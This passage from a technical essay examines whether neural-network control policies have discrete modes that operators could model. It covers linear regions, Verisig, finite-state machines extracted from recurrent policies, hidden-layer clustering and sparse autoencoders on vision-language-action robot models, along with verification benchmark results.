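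*End-to-end QP-based policies* (Vega, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) makes the connection exact for networks with one hidden layer. The output of a ReLU unit is the solution to a small optimisation problem, that of finding the nonnegative number closest to the unit's weighted sum. The outputs of a whole layer together solve one quadratic program, the type of problem many predictive controllers solve. Vega and colleagues trained a policy in this form to swing up a pendulum on a cart and balance it.

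The linear regions of a trained network have the same mathematical form as those of a predictive controller, but a different meaning. In a predictive controller, each region corresponds to a set of limits that the solution has reached. One of these may be a motor's maximum thrust, and a pilot can understand "the motors are at full power" as a condition of the machine. In the trained network, the limit only keeps a hidden unit's output from falling below zero.

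### Verisig's modes are steps in a calculation

Networks with smooth units have no linear regions, but researchers have translated them into hybrid systems too. Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues (2019), in *Verisig*, do this for the sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Its slope at any point is σ(1 − σ). For a unit whose weighted sum is *z*, they define *g*(*t*) = σ(*tz*). This quantity starts at 0.5 when *t* = 0 and follows the differential equation

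d*g*/d*t* = *z* *g* (1 − *g*)

At *t* = 1 it equals σ(*z*), the unit's output. Running the equation for one unit of artificial time therefore computes the unit exactly.

One mode of the hybrid system does this for a whole layer at once. A reset then sets every *g* back to 0.5 and loads the sums for the next layer, and the system enters its next mode. A network with *L* layers, counting the output layer, becomes a hybrid system with *L* + 1 modes. The vehicle's own clock does not advance during the calculation.

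These modes fully meet the definition of a hybrid system, but an operator has no use for them because the system passes through all of them in the same order for every command, whatever the vehicle is doing. They are meant to let existing tools analyse the network and the vehicle together. Ivanov and colleagues tested this approach on Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must first back up one hill to gather speed for the other. They proved that their network would reach the top with a reward of at least 90 from any starting position between −0.59 and −0.40. The proof failed for the remaining starting positions, from −0.60 to −0.59, and a test run from −0.60 then earned only 88.

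### What verification tools can and cannot settle

Murφ's search of the MD-88 model was a reachability analysis, since it checked whether the system could ever reach a certain kind of state. For a learned controller, the same problem is whether the vehicle, starting anywhere in a given set of states, can enter a set of bad ones. A divergence analysis would count as bad any state in which the mental model does not match the machine.

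No algorithm can decide, for every neural-network controller, whether the system it controls will reach a given set of states. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, by Schilling and Zimmermann, proves this by simulating a two-counter machine with a ReLU network. A two-counter machine is a simple program that can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero, and no algorithm can tell for every such program whether it will ever stop. The network has three inputs and three outputs, which hold the current line number and the two counters, and each pass through it carries out one line of the program. The plant, meaning the thing under control, only feeds the network's output back as its next input. The loop reaches the line marked STOP exactly when the program stops, so an algorithm that solved reachability for all such loops would also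 solve the halting problem for two-counter machines.

The network in this proof is feedforward, and the loop through the plant supplies all the memory. Schilling and Zimmermann note that the corresponding question about a single pass, without the loop, is decidable but NP-complete, so known methods can take exponential time. The theorem also does not rule out analyzing particular controllers or answering questions about a fixed number of steps in simple plants. For a class of plants that includes some models of adaptive cruise control, Schilling and Zimmermann show that the problem is semi-decidable, meaning that a search will eventually find a reachable bad state if one exists but may run forever if none does. That is enough for fault-finding in Rushby's sense, although nobody can say in advance how long the search will take.

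Practical limits matter more than this theorem. Every year, the developers of verification tools run them on a shared set of problems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the July 2026 results for four tools and twelve benchmarks. The tools compute an enclosure, a set certain to contain every state the vehicle could reach. If the enclosure avoids the bad states, the controller is safe for the period checked. If the two overlap, the vehicle may be unsafe or the enclosure may be too large.

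Some verification problems are now easy. In a cruise control benchmark, the car ahead brakes suddenly and a network with five layers of 20 units has to keep a safe distance for five seconds. Three of the tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, each took less than four seconds to prove that it does. CORA solved a quadrotor benchmark in 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach took almost an hour, while JuliaReach could not solve it. No tool solved a spacecraft docking problem as stated. For a pole balanced on a cart, CORA succeeded only when the range of each starting value was cut to 40% of its original size.

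Sasaki and colleagues report that the set of solved problems is essentially the same as in 2025. None of the networks has more than a thousand units, five hidden layers or twelve inputs. The racing drone's network has well under a thousand units but 24 inputs. The drone also takes 500 control steps in one second, as many as the cart and pole benchmark takes in its full ten seconds. The report suggests that frequent control steps make the cart and pole hard, because the enclosure can grow a little at every step.

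How a network was trained can affect analysis time as much as its size does. In a navigation benchmark, CORA took 412 seconds to analyze a network trained in the standard way and about 2 seconds to analyze one of the same shape trained to tolerate uncertainty in its observations.

These tools enclose the outputs of many linear regions at once, so they don't need to treat each region as a mode. When the enclosure grows too large, they often divide the starting states into smaller boxes. JuliaReach used 240 boxes for one network and didn't divide the starting states for others. The smaller boxes make the enclosure more precise, and nobody expects an operator to know which one the vehicle started in.

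### Regions against the five tests

Linear regions do best on effect. Knowing the region gives the exact law for the next command, so no other information could improve prediction more. An experimenter can also force a unit on, which changes the pattern while the observation stays fixed. In the lane example at *x* = 0, forcing the first unit to pass on its sum of −1 changes the command from 0 to 2 metres per second. However, the size of the effect varies enormously, and it is tiny for the unit that created the fourth region.

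Linear regions only partly meet the separation test. Their boundaries are mathematically sharp, so it is always clear which region an observation belongs to. But the test also requires distinct kinds of behaviour, and the laws of two neighbouring regions agree at the boundary and may differ only slightly beyond it. For example, a network can approximate the smoothly braking car from the earlier objection with hundreds of regions, with the car braking a little harder in each region than in the one before.

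For a given set of parameters, any correct method finds the same linear regions. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (Orfanos and Lelis, 2023) finds them by rewriting a network as an equivalent tree of if-then-else rules, in which every branch is an activation pattern. But networks that behave the same way can have different regions. Adding two units whose outputs cancel creates new activation patterns without changing any commands, and a tanh network, which has no linear regions, might fly the same course.

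Linear regions mostly lack the persistence expected of modes. A region can be long-lived, as the middle one in the lane example was at four seconds, but its duration depends heavily on the size of the network. If the density of regions is proportional to the number of units, a given path crosses about six times as many boundaries in a network with 192 units as in one with 32, and on average spends about a sixth as long in each region. Sensor noise adds more crossings. On a still day, a vehicle resting close to *x* = 1 would switch between "do nothing" and "correct from the right" whenever its position reading fluctuated, even though the command stayed near zero.

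The linear regions fail most seriously on relevance, because nothing in training ties their boundaries to decisions the operator has to make. The rules of Orfanos and Lelis suggest how hard the regions would be to learn. The depth of their tree equals the number of units in the network, so for a network the size of the racing drone's, a single command would follow from a chain of up to 192 conditions, each involving all the inputs. They keep their own policy networks small because smaller networks give shorter programs, which are often easier to interpret.

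### Merging regions and choosing the threshold

One could reply that nobody proposed showing every region to an operator. Rushby merged states whose differences didn't matter, and an analyst could likewise merge regions with similar gains. The lane controller's fourth region would then merge with its third.

*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) replaces a trained policy with a small number of linear laws, each of which applies to the states closest to one representative point. For Mountain Car, the method found three laws. Their regions are almost parallel, and the command changes from pushing left to pushing right around position −0.828. This corresponds to backing up the hill and then driving forward. An operator could learn this description and could also get it wrong.

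The number of regions depends on the minimum distance between representative points, which the user chooses. In a simple goal-reaching task, a distance of 0.3 gave nine regions and a distance of 0.6 gave three, so the count is not a property of the original policy alone. The simplified policy is also a different controller from the network, so a divergence analysis of it could miss a surprise that only the network would produce.

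Merging by gain has a deeper problem, because the effect of a gain depends on how the vehicle moves. Suppose there is no wind, but the road slopes away to the right beyond 1 metre, so that the vehicle slides outwards at 1.995 metres per second for every metre past that point. With the original three regions, the correction of 2 metres per second for every metre is slightly larger than the slide, so the vehicle always moves slowly back. With the fourth region, its outward speed beyond *x* = 2 is 0.005(*x* − 1) − 0.01. This is negative up to *x* = 3 and positive after it, so a vehicle that gets more than 3 metres out runs off the road. The difference of 0.01 in the gain, which looked safe to ignore, therefore determines whether the operator has to take over.

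An analyst can also make the opposite error of separating laws that require the same response from the operator. On a flat road, a gain of −4 instead of −2 would bring the vehicle back sooner, but the operator might not need to do anything differently. An analyst who merges laws by gain would keep these two separate and combine the two that differ in safety.

Merging regions by closed-loop behaviour avoids both errors, but the analyst must first work out how the vehicle behaves. The operator's task should set the threshold. If the operator must step in whenever the vehicle won't return unaided, the dividing line on the sloping road is at 3 metres. The nearest boundary between linear regions is at 2 metres. A network with different linear regions that gave the same commands would still have its dividing line at 3 metres.

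## Finite-state machines extracted from a policy's memory

The capture function of the MD-88 autopilot depended on the past, unlike a linear region, which depends only on the current observation. Among learned controllers, a recurrent policy matches the capture function most closely, because its memory can put it in a condition that cannot be determined from the current observation.

*Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu, 2020) describes an agent that moves among three places that all look blue to it and has to reach a goal outside them. If it always moves up, it succeeds one time in three. With two memory states, it can alternate. In the first state it moves up and switches to the second, and in the second it moves down and switches back, so an observer who sees only blue can't tell which way it will move next. This controller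 meets the required success rate of 90%.

A trained network has no such numbered states, so before running a search like Rushby's, an analyst must find out whether a few discrete states can replace the network's memory vector.

### Quantized bottleneck insertion

Carr and colleagues adapted a method from *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018). It turns a recurrent policy into a Moore machine, a finite state machine in which every state has one action attached and the next state depends on the present state and the observation. The method has six steps:

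1. Run the trained policy many times. Record its memory vectors and the features it computes from each observation.
2. Train an autoencoder on the memory vectors. This is a network that squeezes its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Each unit of the code may take only the values −1, 0 and 1. Train a second autoencoder on the observation features.
3. Insert both into the policy, so that memory and observations have to pass through the codes at every time step.
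4. If the policy now performs worse, fine-tune it to give the same action probabilities as the original.
5. Run it again, list the codes that occur, and tabulate which memory code follows each combination of memory code and observation code.
6. Minimize the resulting machine by merging states that lead to the same actions whatever observations follow.

A unit ending in an ordinary tanh rarely settles at 0, because tanh is steep there. Koul and colleagues therefore used 1.5 tanh(*x*) + 0.5 tanh(−3*x*), whose slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, and rounded the result. Rounding has no useful gradient, so during training they treated it as if it passed its input through unchanged.

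A memory code of 64 three-valued units has 3⁶⁴ possible values, about 3 × 10³⁰, but a policy visits very few of them. One policy that played the Atari game Pong used 380 codes, which minimization reduced to four. With other bottleneck sizes, minimization left three.

### Four known modes, and three states in Pong

Koul and colleagues built an environment called Mode Counter to test whether the method recovers the right machine. The environment passes through four hidden modes, and the agent is rewarded only if it picks the current mode's action at every step. In the Amnesia version, the current observation reveals the mode. In Blind, observations carry no information, so the agent has to count time steps. Tracker requires both counting and observing. Each policy had eight memory units.

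The researchers tried four combinations of bottleneck sizes on each version. In 11 of the 12 cases, the minimized machine was the smallest correct one. The exception was a Tracker machine that had 50 states instead of 10 and was right 98% of the time.

This is good evidence that the method can find a finite machine where one exists. But the correct machines for Blind and Tracker have ten states, although the environment has four modes. The extra states count how long the current mode has lasted. An operator would want to know the mode and perhaps roughly when it will end, but would have little use for a separate name for each count.

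The Pong policy won every point, and its smallest machine had three memory states and ten kinds of observation. Koul and colleagues set up the game with three actions, and a Moore machine needs at least one state for each action it uses. Each observation led to the same state whatever the state before it, so the three states just represent the three actions, and the machine doesn't use memory to choose between them. An operator who could see its observations would always know which action came next.

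In Bowling, by contrast, the machine had between 24 and 33 states and only one kind of observation, so its actions did not depend on what was on the screen. It played a fixed sequence of actions that ended in a loop, which Koul and colleagues say was not obvious from watching it play.

### What minimization hides

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the minimized machines hard to understand. Minimization preserves the sequence of actions, regardless of what each state means. In Pong and Bowling, it grouped into one state frames that people see as quite different situations.

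It can also damage the policy. Danesh and colleagues extracted two machines from policies for Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task. They kept the memory bottleneck at 32 units and changed only the observation bottleneck:

| Observation bottleneck | States before | Score before | States after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 units | 1,426 | 180.4 | 41 | 165 |
| 64 units | 1,389 | 204.9 | 19 | 147 |

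The likely cause is gaps in the transition table. The minimization algorithm may assume that an unrecorded transition can lead to any state, which does no harm unless the policy later encounters that transition. The other results fit this explanation. Minimization did not lower scores in any of seven Atari games, which were deterministic and so played out the same way every time, but it did in Lunar Lander and in Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, where the runs varied.

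Danesh and colleagues instead start from the full machine and simplify how it is drawn, replacing each chain of states without branches with a single arrow. This leaves the decision points, the states from which different observations lead to different next states. One Bowling machine with 630 states had five decision points. The researchers then test whether each branch matters by removing it, sending the machine down the most-used branch instead, and checking the score.

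Removing every branch that depended on an observation did not lower the score in any of the seven Atari games. One Pong machine, for example, entered one of several loops at the start of each round, depending on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Any of the loops would have won. In Lunar Lander, by contrast, 184 of 195 decision points remained in one machine and 230 of 249 in the other.

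Koul and colleagues describe a Pong policy that needs no memory, and Danesh and colleagues describe one that needs no observations. Both descriptions can be right, because in a deterministic game the frame and the time step can each be inferred from the other. But they imply different behavior after something unexpected changes the screen. The first machine would react to the change, while the second would continue its sequence.

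Another problem is that the removal test measures whether a branch affects performance, while divergence analysis needs to find branches that could surprise an operator. Danesh and colleagues compare an unnecessary branch to a driver who chooses between two equally good roads by whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The choice doesn't change the arrival time, but it would surprise a passenger who expected the other road, and an operator surprised in the same way might take over unnecessarily.

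### A controller with continuous thrust

Lu and Liu (2019), in *A²*, extended the method from Atari games, which have a handful of actions, to a simulated underwater platform with continuous actions. The platform has to hold its position while waves push it with up to one and a half times its maximum thrust. The controller has to use its memory to infer the pattern of the waves from their effects.

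Lu and Liu added a third bottleneck for the thrust command, with four units that allow at most 81 discrete commands. With all three bottlenecks in place, the controller earned about 12% less reward than the original. In 400 runs it visited 16,931 memory codes. Minimization reduced these to 114 states, still too many to interpret, so Lu and Liu kept only the states visited in at least 17 of 20 test runs.

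Six states remained. One was the starting state, with almost no thrust, and the other five stood for full thrust along all three axes, in different combinations of directions. In 14 of the 20 runs, the controller settled into a repeating cycle among these states, in time with the waves. Lu and Liu point out that engineers have designed this kind of switching by hand for vehicles that often reach their thrust limits. They compare the extracted states to the modes of a hybrid system, but note that the continuous control law between switches is missing.

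Of the results in this line of work, this one comes closest to finding an autopilot's modes in a learned controller of a moving vehicle. An operator could understand a condition such as "pushing up and to the left at full power". But the selection rule discards any state that only a few runs visit, and those are the states a search for surprises needs.

More recent work suggests that the memory may be continuous even when the behaviour switches. *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) interprets a recurrent policy's memory as a co-state, a quantity from optimal control theory that measures how much a slight change in each variable describing the vehicle would change the total future cost. The policy's output layer then picks the best action given those sensitivities. Training the memory to approximate a co-state improved policies on difficult walking tasks,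 including for two humanoid robots.

A co-state varies continuously, so on this account the memory has no modes to find. A continuous memory can still produce switching. In the textbook case where thrust is limited but not penalized, the best command is full thrust in a direction set by the sign of some combination of co-states. The underwater platform's full-thrust states could arise this way, with their discreteness coming from the thrust limit.

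Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, found task phases in continuous recordings of robot arms. They clustered the observations, trained a recurrent network to summarize the history, and built a state machine from the result. In one machine, the robot returns to the previous phase and tries again when an insertion fails, a transition that a supervisor would want to know about. But the state machine gives only a rough command, and a second network adds the correction needed for precise movement. A language model named the phases.

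Pan and colleagues also built a machine from the internal features of a pretrained vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Such models are usually transformers, which reprocess a window of past inputs and have no memory vector to put through a bottleneck. Pan and colleagues therefore trained a new recurrent network to summarize the history, and the training pushes its memory states apart whenever the observation cluster changes. The resulting phases describe a successful replacement for the original model, so they are weaker evidence about how the original works. For transformers that generate text, *Moving Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (2025) describes work from 2024 that treats the network as a black box and approximates its transitions with a finite automaton.

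### When no finite machine exists

*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) presents a classical theorem about formal languages that gives the condition for an exact finite-state machine to exist. Applied to a controller, the theorem groups two observation histories together if the controller would respond identically to any observations that followed. A finite-state machine can match the controller exactly only if the number of these groups is finite.

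Many useful memories don't meet this condition. For example, a controller might keep a running average of the wind, *m*ₜ = 0.9*m*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1*o*ₜ, and steer against it with the command *u*ₜ = −*m*ₜ. Each average leads to a different next command, so there are infinitely many groups and any finite machine is an approximation. Rounding in a real computer makes the number of groups finite, but far too large to search.

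Marzouk also discusses a long-standing hypothesis that memory vectors form clusters in networks trained on finite-state tasks. This would explain why extraction works so well on Mode Counter, which a finite-state machine can solve perfectly. Staying upright in gusting wind is not a finite-state task, so extraction may not work as well there.

Even on suitable tasks, testing cannot establish that an extracted machine is correct. *Differentiable Exact Learning* extracted machines from networks trained to do arithmetic on a grid, and proved that the machines add and multiply numbers of any length correctly. The proof extends to the network only if further runs would not change the extracted machine. The evidence for that is a sample of runs, and in one case the machine stopped changing after 23 runs. The paper also constructs an adding machine that matches the correct one on every input up to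 the training length but stops too early on longer inputs. This machine needs only 14 states, compared with 11 for the correct one. For controllers acting in an unbounded environment, the paper proves that no general procedure can determine how long the test inputs need to be.

### Whether the states can serve as modes

Extracted states do well on the test of effect. Once the bottleneck is in place, the past can influence the next action only through the code, and an experimenter can overwrite the code while keeping the observation the same. This establishes the effect in the modified network. To establish it in the original network, the experimenter would have to replace the memory vector with the one the decoder produces for another state and check that the network's behaviour changes in the same way.

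Rounding always makes the codes separate, whether or not the policy's behaviour falls into separate kinds. A bottleneck would just as readily divide a continuous quantity, such as the running average of the wind, into steps. The drop in performance when the bottleneck is inserted gives a clue about the behaviour itself. In Pong, the score fell only from 21 to 20 before fine-tuning. In Breakout, it fell from 773 to between 25 and 85, and fine-tuning raised it to no more than 423. The Breakout policy evidently relied on distinctions that the codes had lost.

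How long states last varies between machines. In the Bowling policy's machine, most states last a single time step in a fixed sequence, which is too short for an operator to hold a belief about them. Danesh and colleagues join a sequence of states into one arrow, which gives longer phases that fit the test better.

The weakest point of this approach is stability, because the number of states depends on how the machine is extracted. Changing the observation bottleneck reduced the Lunar Lander machine from 41 states to 19. Koul and colleagues also trained networks to recognize strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones, which takes four states. A bottleneck of 16 units gave four states, but one of 8 units gave 115. *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) extracts controllers from recurrent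 policies by two methods. On a maze problem the controllers performed almost equally well, but one method produced 20 memory states on average and the other, which lets the user set the maximum number of states, produced 3. Machines of different sizes can behave identically, so these results do not rule out a common underlying structure, but an analyst cannot simply read the states off the network.

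Minimization merges states according to the actions they produce, whether or not the operator needs to tell those actions apart. Before minimizing, an analyst could replace each state's motor command with a label that matters to the operator, such as "will stop at the selected altitude" or "will not stop". The merged states would then preserve that difference, as far as the original codes contain it.

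### Searching the machine in place of the network

Extracted machines are useful mainly because existing tools can search them. Carr and colleagues combine theirs with a finite model of the environment and pass both to PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities. If the controller misses its target, PRISM identifies the combinations of memory state and location where it fails. The researchers then allow more memory states or, if the controller's choices there look almost random, retrain the network. In their largest problem, which had 160,000 environment states, the extracted controller used nine memory states and met its goal with probability 0.98.

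Hudák and colleagues do the same with another model checker, Storm, on models with up to 520,000 states. In the largest, a drone problem, the network succeeded in about 61% of simulated runs and the extracted controllers in 58%. In some harder problems the gap was wider and grew as the network improved. The gap closed when the extracted controller could use continuous memory, so the restriction to a few states had caused the gap.

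Divergence analysis would add the operator's mental model as a third component, alongside the machine and the environment. These problems all have discrete observations and actions, so analyzing a flying vehicle, which moves continuously, would also require a simplified model of its motion.

The guarantees apply to the extracted finite-state machine. If engineers install that machine in the vehicle, the only loss is some performance. If the network stays in control, any difference between the two can mislead the search. Suppose the machine picks the same action as the network on 99.9% of steps and errors are independent. At 500 steps a second, the two agree for a full second only 61% of the time. An error in the machine's memory is worse than an error in a single action because it lasts. A machine that misses one transition, such as capture disarming itself, can be wrong about everything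 that follows.

Rounding can even create a mode that the network lacks. The single memory unit discussed earlier, *m*ₜ = tanh(2*m*ₜ₋₁ + *o*ₜ), rests near 0.96 or −0.96. If its memory is rounded to −1, 0 or 1 after every step, an input of 2 takes it from −1 to tanh(0) = 0, and it stays there if there is no further input. Without rounding, the unit would go on to 0.96. Searching the rounded version would turn up a third mode in which the controller can get stuck, and an operator who expected it to switch to 0.96 would seem to be wrong.

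A fault found on the extracted automaton can be a false alarm, which replaying the same sequence on the network will expose. *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues, 2020) builds this check into a procedure that learns an automaton by querying the network. If the network reproduces the fault, it is real. Otherwise, the procedure uses the failed example to improve the automaton. For a vehicle, the replay has to include the simulator, since each command changes the next observation.

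When the search finds nothing, there is no comparable remedy. Khmelnitsky and colleagues then compare the automaton with the network on random samples, so the result holds only up to a stated probability of error and for the kind of inputs they sampled. Sampling can still miss rare situations. When Koul and colleagues collected training data for the Breakout bottlenecks, they made the policy act at random 30% of the time in part of each run, to add variety. The extracted machine still failed at a point reached only after clearing the first board, where the player must press the fire button to continue. The machine never pressed it, and the game timed out.

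## Clusters and features in a policy's internal activity

Extracting a finite-state machine requires a memory vector, which feedforward policies and most vision-language-action models lack. But every neural-network policy has hidden layers, and its modes might appear in their activity. The last hidden layer determines the command, so observations that produce nearly the same activity there get nearly the same command. If the activity from many runs forms a few separate clusters, each cluster might correspond to one way of behaving.

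To find such clumps, the analyst records a hidden layer at every time step while the policy runs, compresses the recorded vectors to fewer dimensions, clusters them, and looks at what the machine was doing in each cluster. Unlike quantizing the memory states, clustering does not change the policy.

### Clusters on Mountain Car

Remman and Lekkas (2024), in *Discovering Behavioral Modes in Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Using Trajectory Clustering*, tried this on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car sits between two hills. They define behaviour modes as consistent tactics in particular situations. Their feedforward policy had to reach the goal as fast as possible. They ran it from 100 starting states spread evenly over the possible positions and velocities, and recorded the 64 outputs of the last hidden layer at each step.

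PaCMAP, a program designed to keep neighbouring points close together and distant ones apart, compressed these 64 numbers to 13. Another program, TRACLUS, cut each run's path through the 13-dimensional space wherever the path changed abruptly, then grouped the pieces that ran close together in similar directions.

TRACLUS found 17 clusters without compression and 42 with it. Remman and Lekkas prefer the 42 because some of the 17 mixed different behaviours. One of them included the car pushing right while moving right, pushing left while moving right, and pushing left while moving left. However, they chose PaCMAP's main setting by looking for the picture that separated the data most clearly, and choosing settings this way tends to produce clear separation. The method described earlier, which replaces a policy with a few linear laws, needed only three laws for its own Mountain Car policy.

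Distance in a hidden layer is also an imperfect guide to behaviour. The network computes the car's command, a single number, from a weighted sum of the 64 outputs, so the activity can change in 63 independent directions without affecting the command. Two moments may be far apart in the hidden layer even though the car does the same thing in both.

Remman and Lekkas used the clusters to look for mistakes in the region where the car has barely enough energy to climb straight to the goal. In one run, the car began in a cluster that they had interpreted as a direct climb, but then turned back for a run-up. Forcing the first push left raised the reward from 17 to 22. In another run, the car began in a cluster where it was reversing the direction of its push. Forcing the first three pushes right raised the reward from 37 to 41. Each step lowers the reward by one point, so the car arrived five steps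 sooner in the first case and four in the second.

The clusters helped two researchers who understood the task find places where the policy wasted time. But the researchers picked single runs because something looked wrong, and without a comparison with other runs, it is unclear whether the clusters identify mistakes better than chance. Remman and Lekkas concede that knowledge of the task alone could have exposed these mistakes in such a simple environment. The edits changed the car's actions, not the hidden layer, so they are not evidence that the clusters affect behaviour.

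Another pair of runs is more worrying for divergence analysis. Both began in the same cluster, but one car drove straight up to the goal and the other backed up the left hill first. Someone supervising the car would want to know which it was about to do, and couldn't tell from the starting cluster.

### Cluster counts in a large robot model

*Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wulff, Lanza and colleagues, 2026) applied clustering to a much larger network, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, which has three billion parameters. One part of the network processes the camera image and the instruction. A second part, the action decoder, starts from random noise and refines it into movement commands in four rounds, using the first part's output in each round.

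Wulff and colleagues recorded 24,000 samples, 1,000 from each of 24 tasks in which a humanoid robot picks up objects on a table and puts them down. They clustered the samples separately for each layer, starting with every sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merging the two closest clusters until no two were closer than a set distance.

They prepared the data in four ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses each vector to the 100 combinations of its entries that vary most. Attention weighting replaces the decoder's own activity with the output of the first part, scaled by how much attention the decoder pays to each piece of it. The other two preparations used both steps or neither. The results below are averages over layers and refinement rounds:

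| Preparation | Number of clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,704 | 0.08 |
| Attention weighting | 3,835 | 0.14 |
| PCA | 26 | 0.13 |
| Attention weighting and PCA | 7 | 0.16 |

The silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. For each sample, let *a* be its average distance to the other members of its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The sample's score is

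*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the overall score is the average over all samples. It is close to 1 for compact clusters that lie far apart and close to 0 for samples on a border. A sample that scores 0.16 is, on average, 84% as far from its own cluster's members as from those of the next cluster. Distances between points become more alike as the number of dimensions grows, so real groups can also score low. Still, scores like these give little reason to think that the samples fall into distinct kinds, as the separation test requires.

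With no preparation, there are about one and a half samples per cluster, so the program has hardly grouped anything. With both steps, there are more than 3,000 samples per cluster. Wulff and colleagues attribute the very high cluster counts to the large number of dimensions and to noise in the early refinement rounds. They also tried a range of merging distances for each layer and preparation and kept those that worked best, so the counts depend on the researchers' choices as well as on the network.

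This is a serious problem for stability, which requires that another reasonable method find the same modes. Adding PCA, a routine step, reduced the average count from 15,704 to 26. An analyst building a model like Rushby's would have to decide whether this robot has seven modes or thousands.

Methods that find different numbers of clusters can still agree, since the large clusters may be unions of small ones. An analyst could check this by testing whether samples that share a small cluster also share a large one. If they do, the analyst can choose the level that suits the operator's task. Otherwise, the methods have divided the activity in incompatible ways, and the analyst has no basis for preferring one list of modes to another.

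Wulff and colleagues did find that clusters in the same layer stayed similar from one refinement round to the next. This is a weaker kind of stability, because the comparison is between successive stages of one calculation using the same method. Clusters late in the decoder also separated task stages and arm positions better than clusters in the first part did. But when a second AI model named the largest clusters from their most typical samples, most names described picking up an object and putting it in a container. This is partly because the tasks were very similar, but an operator could not use such names to tell the clusters apart.

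### Sparse autoencoders

Clustering assigns each moment to exactly one group. This suits the MD-88's pitch modes, which exclude one another, but not its capture function, which could be armed or disarmed in several of those modes. A clustering program would have to find each combination of pitch mode and capture state separately.

A sparse autoencoder can represent conditions that overlap. The autoencoders used for extracting state machines squeeze a vector into a short code. A sparse autoencoder expands it into a longer one, in which almost every entry is zero. It approximates the activity vector *x* as

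*x* ≈ *b* + α₁*u*₁ + α₂*u*₂ + … + αₘ*u*ₘ

Each *u*ᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and the nonnegative number αᵢ measures how active that feature is. One common training method minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ(α₁ + … + αₘ), that pushes most of the α's to zero.

One autoencoder for OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model with seven billion parameters, converts a vector of 4,096 numbers into a code for 16,384 features. About fifty features are on at once, so a feature is more like `capture_armed` than a pitch mode. But a feature can be on weakly or strongly, so the analyst still has to choose a threshold before treating it as true or false.

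Researchers train sparse autoencoders because they suspect that networks represent more quantities than they have units, so each unit mixes several unrelated quantities. This hypothesis, called superposition, is disputed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that earlier researchers had misread the main evidence for it. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. The essay presents this as a working hypothesis and covers image and language models, not robot policies. If it also holds for robot policies, an analyst could look for modes in the network's own units.

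Many features may be too specific to serve as modes. Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, found some features that correspond to general movements and others that correspond to memorised training episodes. Fine-tuning on small datasets increased memorisation, while larger datasets promoted general features. A feature that is active only when the robot replays one training episode would not help an operator predict what the robot does elsewhere.

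### Features tied to events

In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) start from the robot's movements and look for features that change with them. They studied OpenVLA and another model, π0.5, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. For each run, they found the smallest set of points that, when joined by straight lines, stayed close to the gripper's path. A run had about four to seven such points. They then grouped similar points from different runs of the same task, using the camera images, the robot's position and the progress of the run, and discarded groups that appeared in fewer than half the runs. The remaining groups were recurring events such as approaching, grasping and releasing an object.

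A feature scored highly if it spiked, switched on or switched off at these events. Jin and colleagues tested the five best-scoring features in OpenVLA by setting them to zero, one at a time, throughout a run. The success rate fell from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Zeroing features that were simply very active lowered it only to about 64%, and zeroing random ones did not lower it. In OpenVLA, then, the timing of a feature's activity is a better guide to the feature's importance than how strong the activity is.

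π0.5, like GR00T, has a separate action decoder. Zeroing almost any highly ranked feature in that decoder cut the success rate from 96% to nearly zero, whether or not the ranking had used events. Zeroing single features in the part that processes images and language made almost no difference. A large effect alone does not make a feature a mode, since anything that disables the robot would also stop it from succeeding.

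Further tests failed to link features to particular behaviours. In OpenVLA, suppressing features chosen for events in one task lowered success by 17.8 percentage points in that task and by 17.3 in a different one. In π0.5's decoder, a milder suppression of selected features reduced success from 99% to 77%. Equally large changes along PCA directions reduced it to 79.5%, so the features had little advantage over a much simpler method.

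Amplifying a feature sometimes changed how π0.5 did a task without making it fail. In one task, amplifying a selected feature by half made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 centimetres higher. In another task, amplifying a feature that the researchers had picked at random raised the lift by 6.1 centimetres. When they gave the robot an unrelated instruction, amplifying a different lift-related feature did not produce the lift by itself. The unmodified robot put the bowl on the stove in 9 of 30 runs despite that instruction, which would be an automation surprise that anyone could find by watching the robot.

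The features also depended on the random seed used to train the autoencoder, with at most two of the top five matching between seeds. For OpenVLA, the autoencoder's approximation captured 99.5% of the variance in the activity, but success fell from 68.0% to 34.8% when Jin and colleagues substituted it for the real activity. A divergence analysis that modelled only the features could therefore miss surprises that depend on the remaining 0.5%.

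### Features tied to failures

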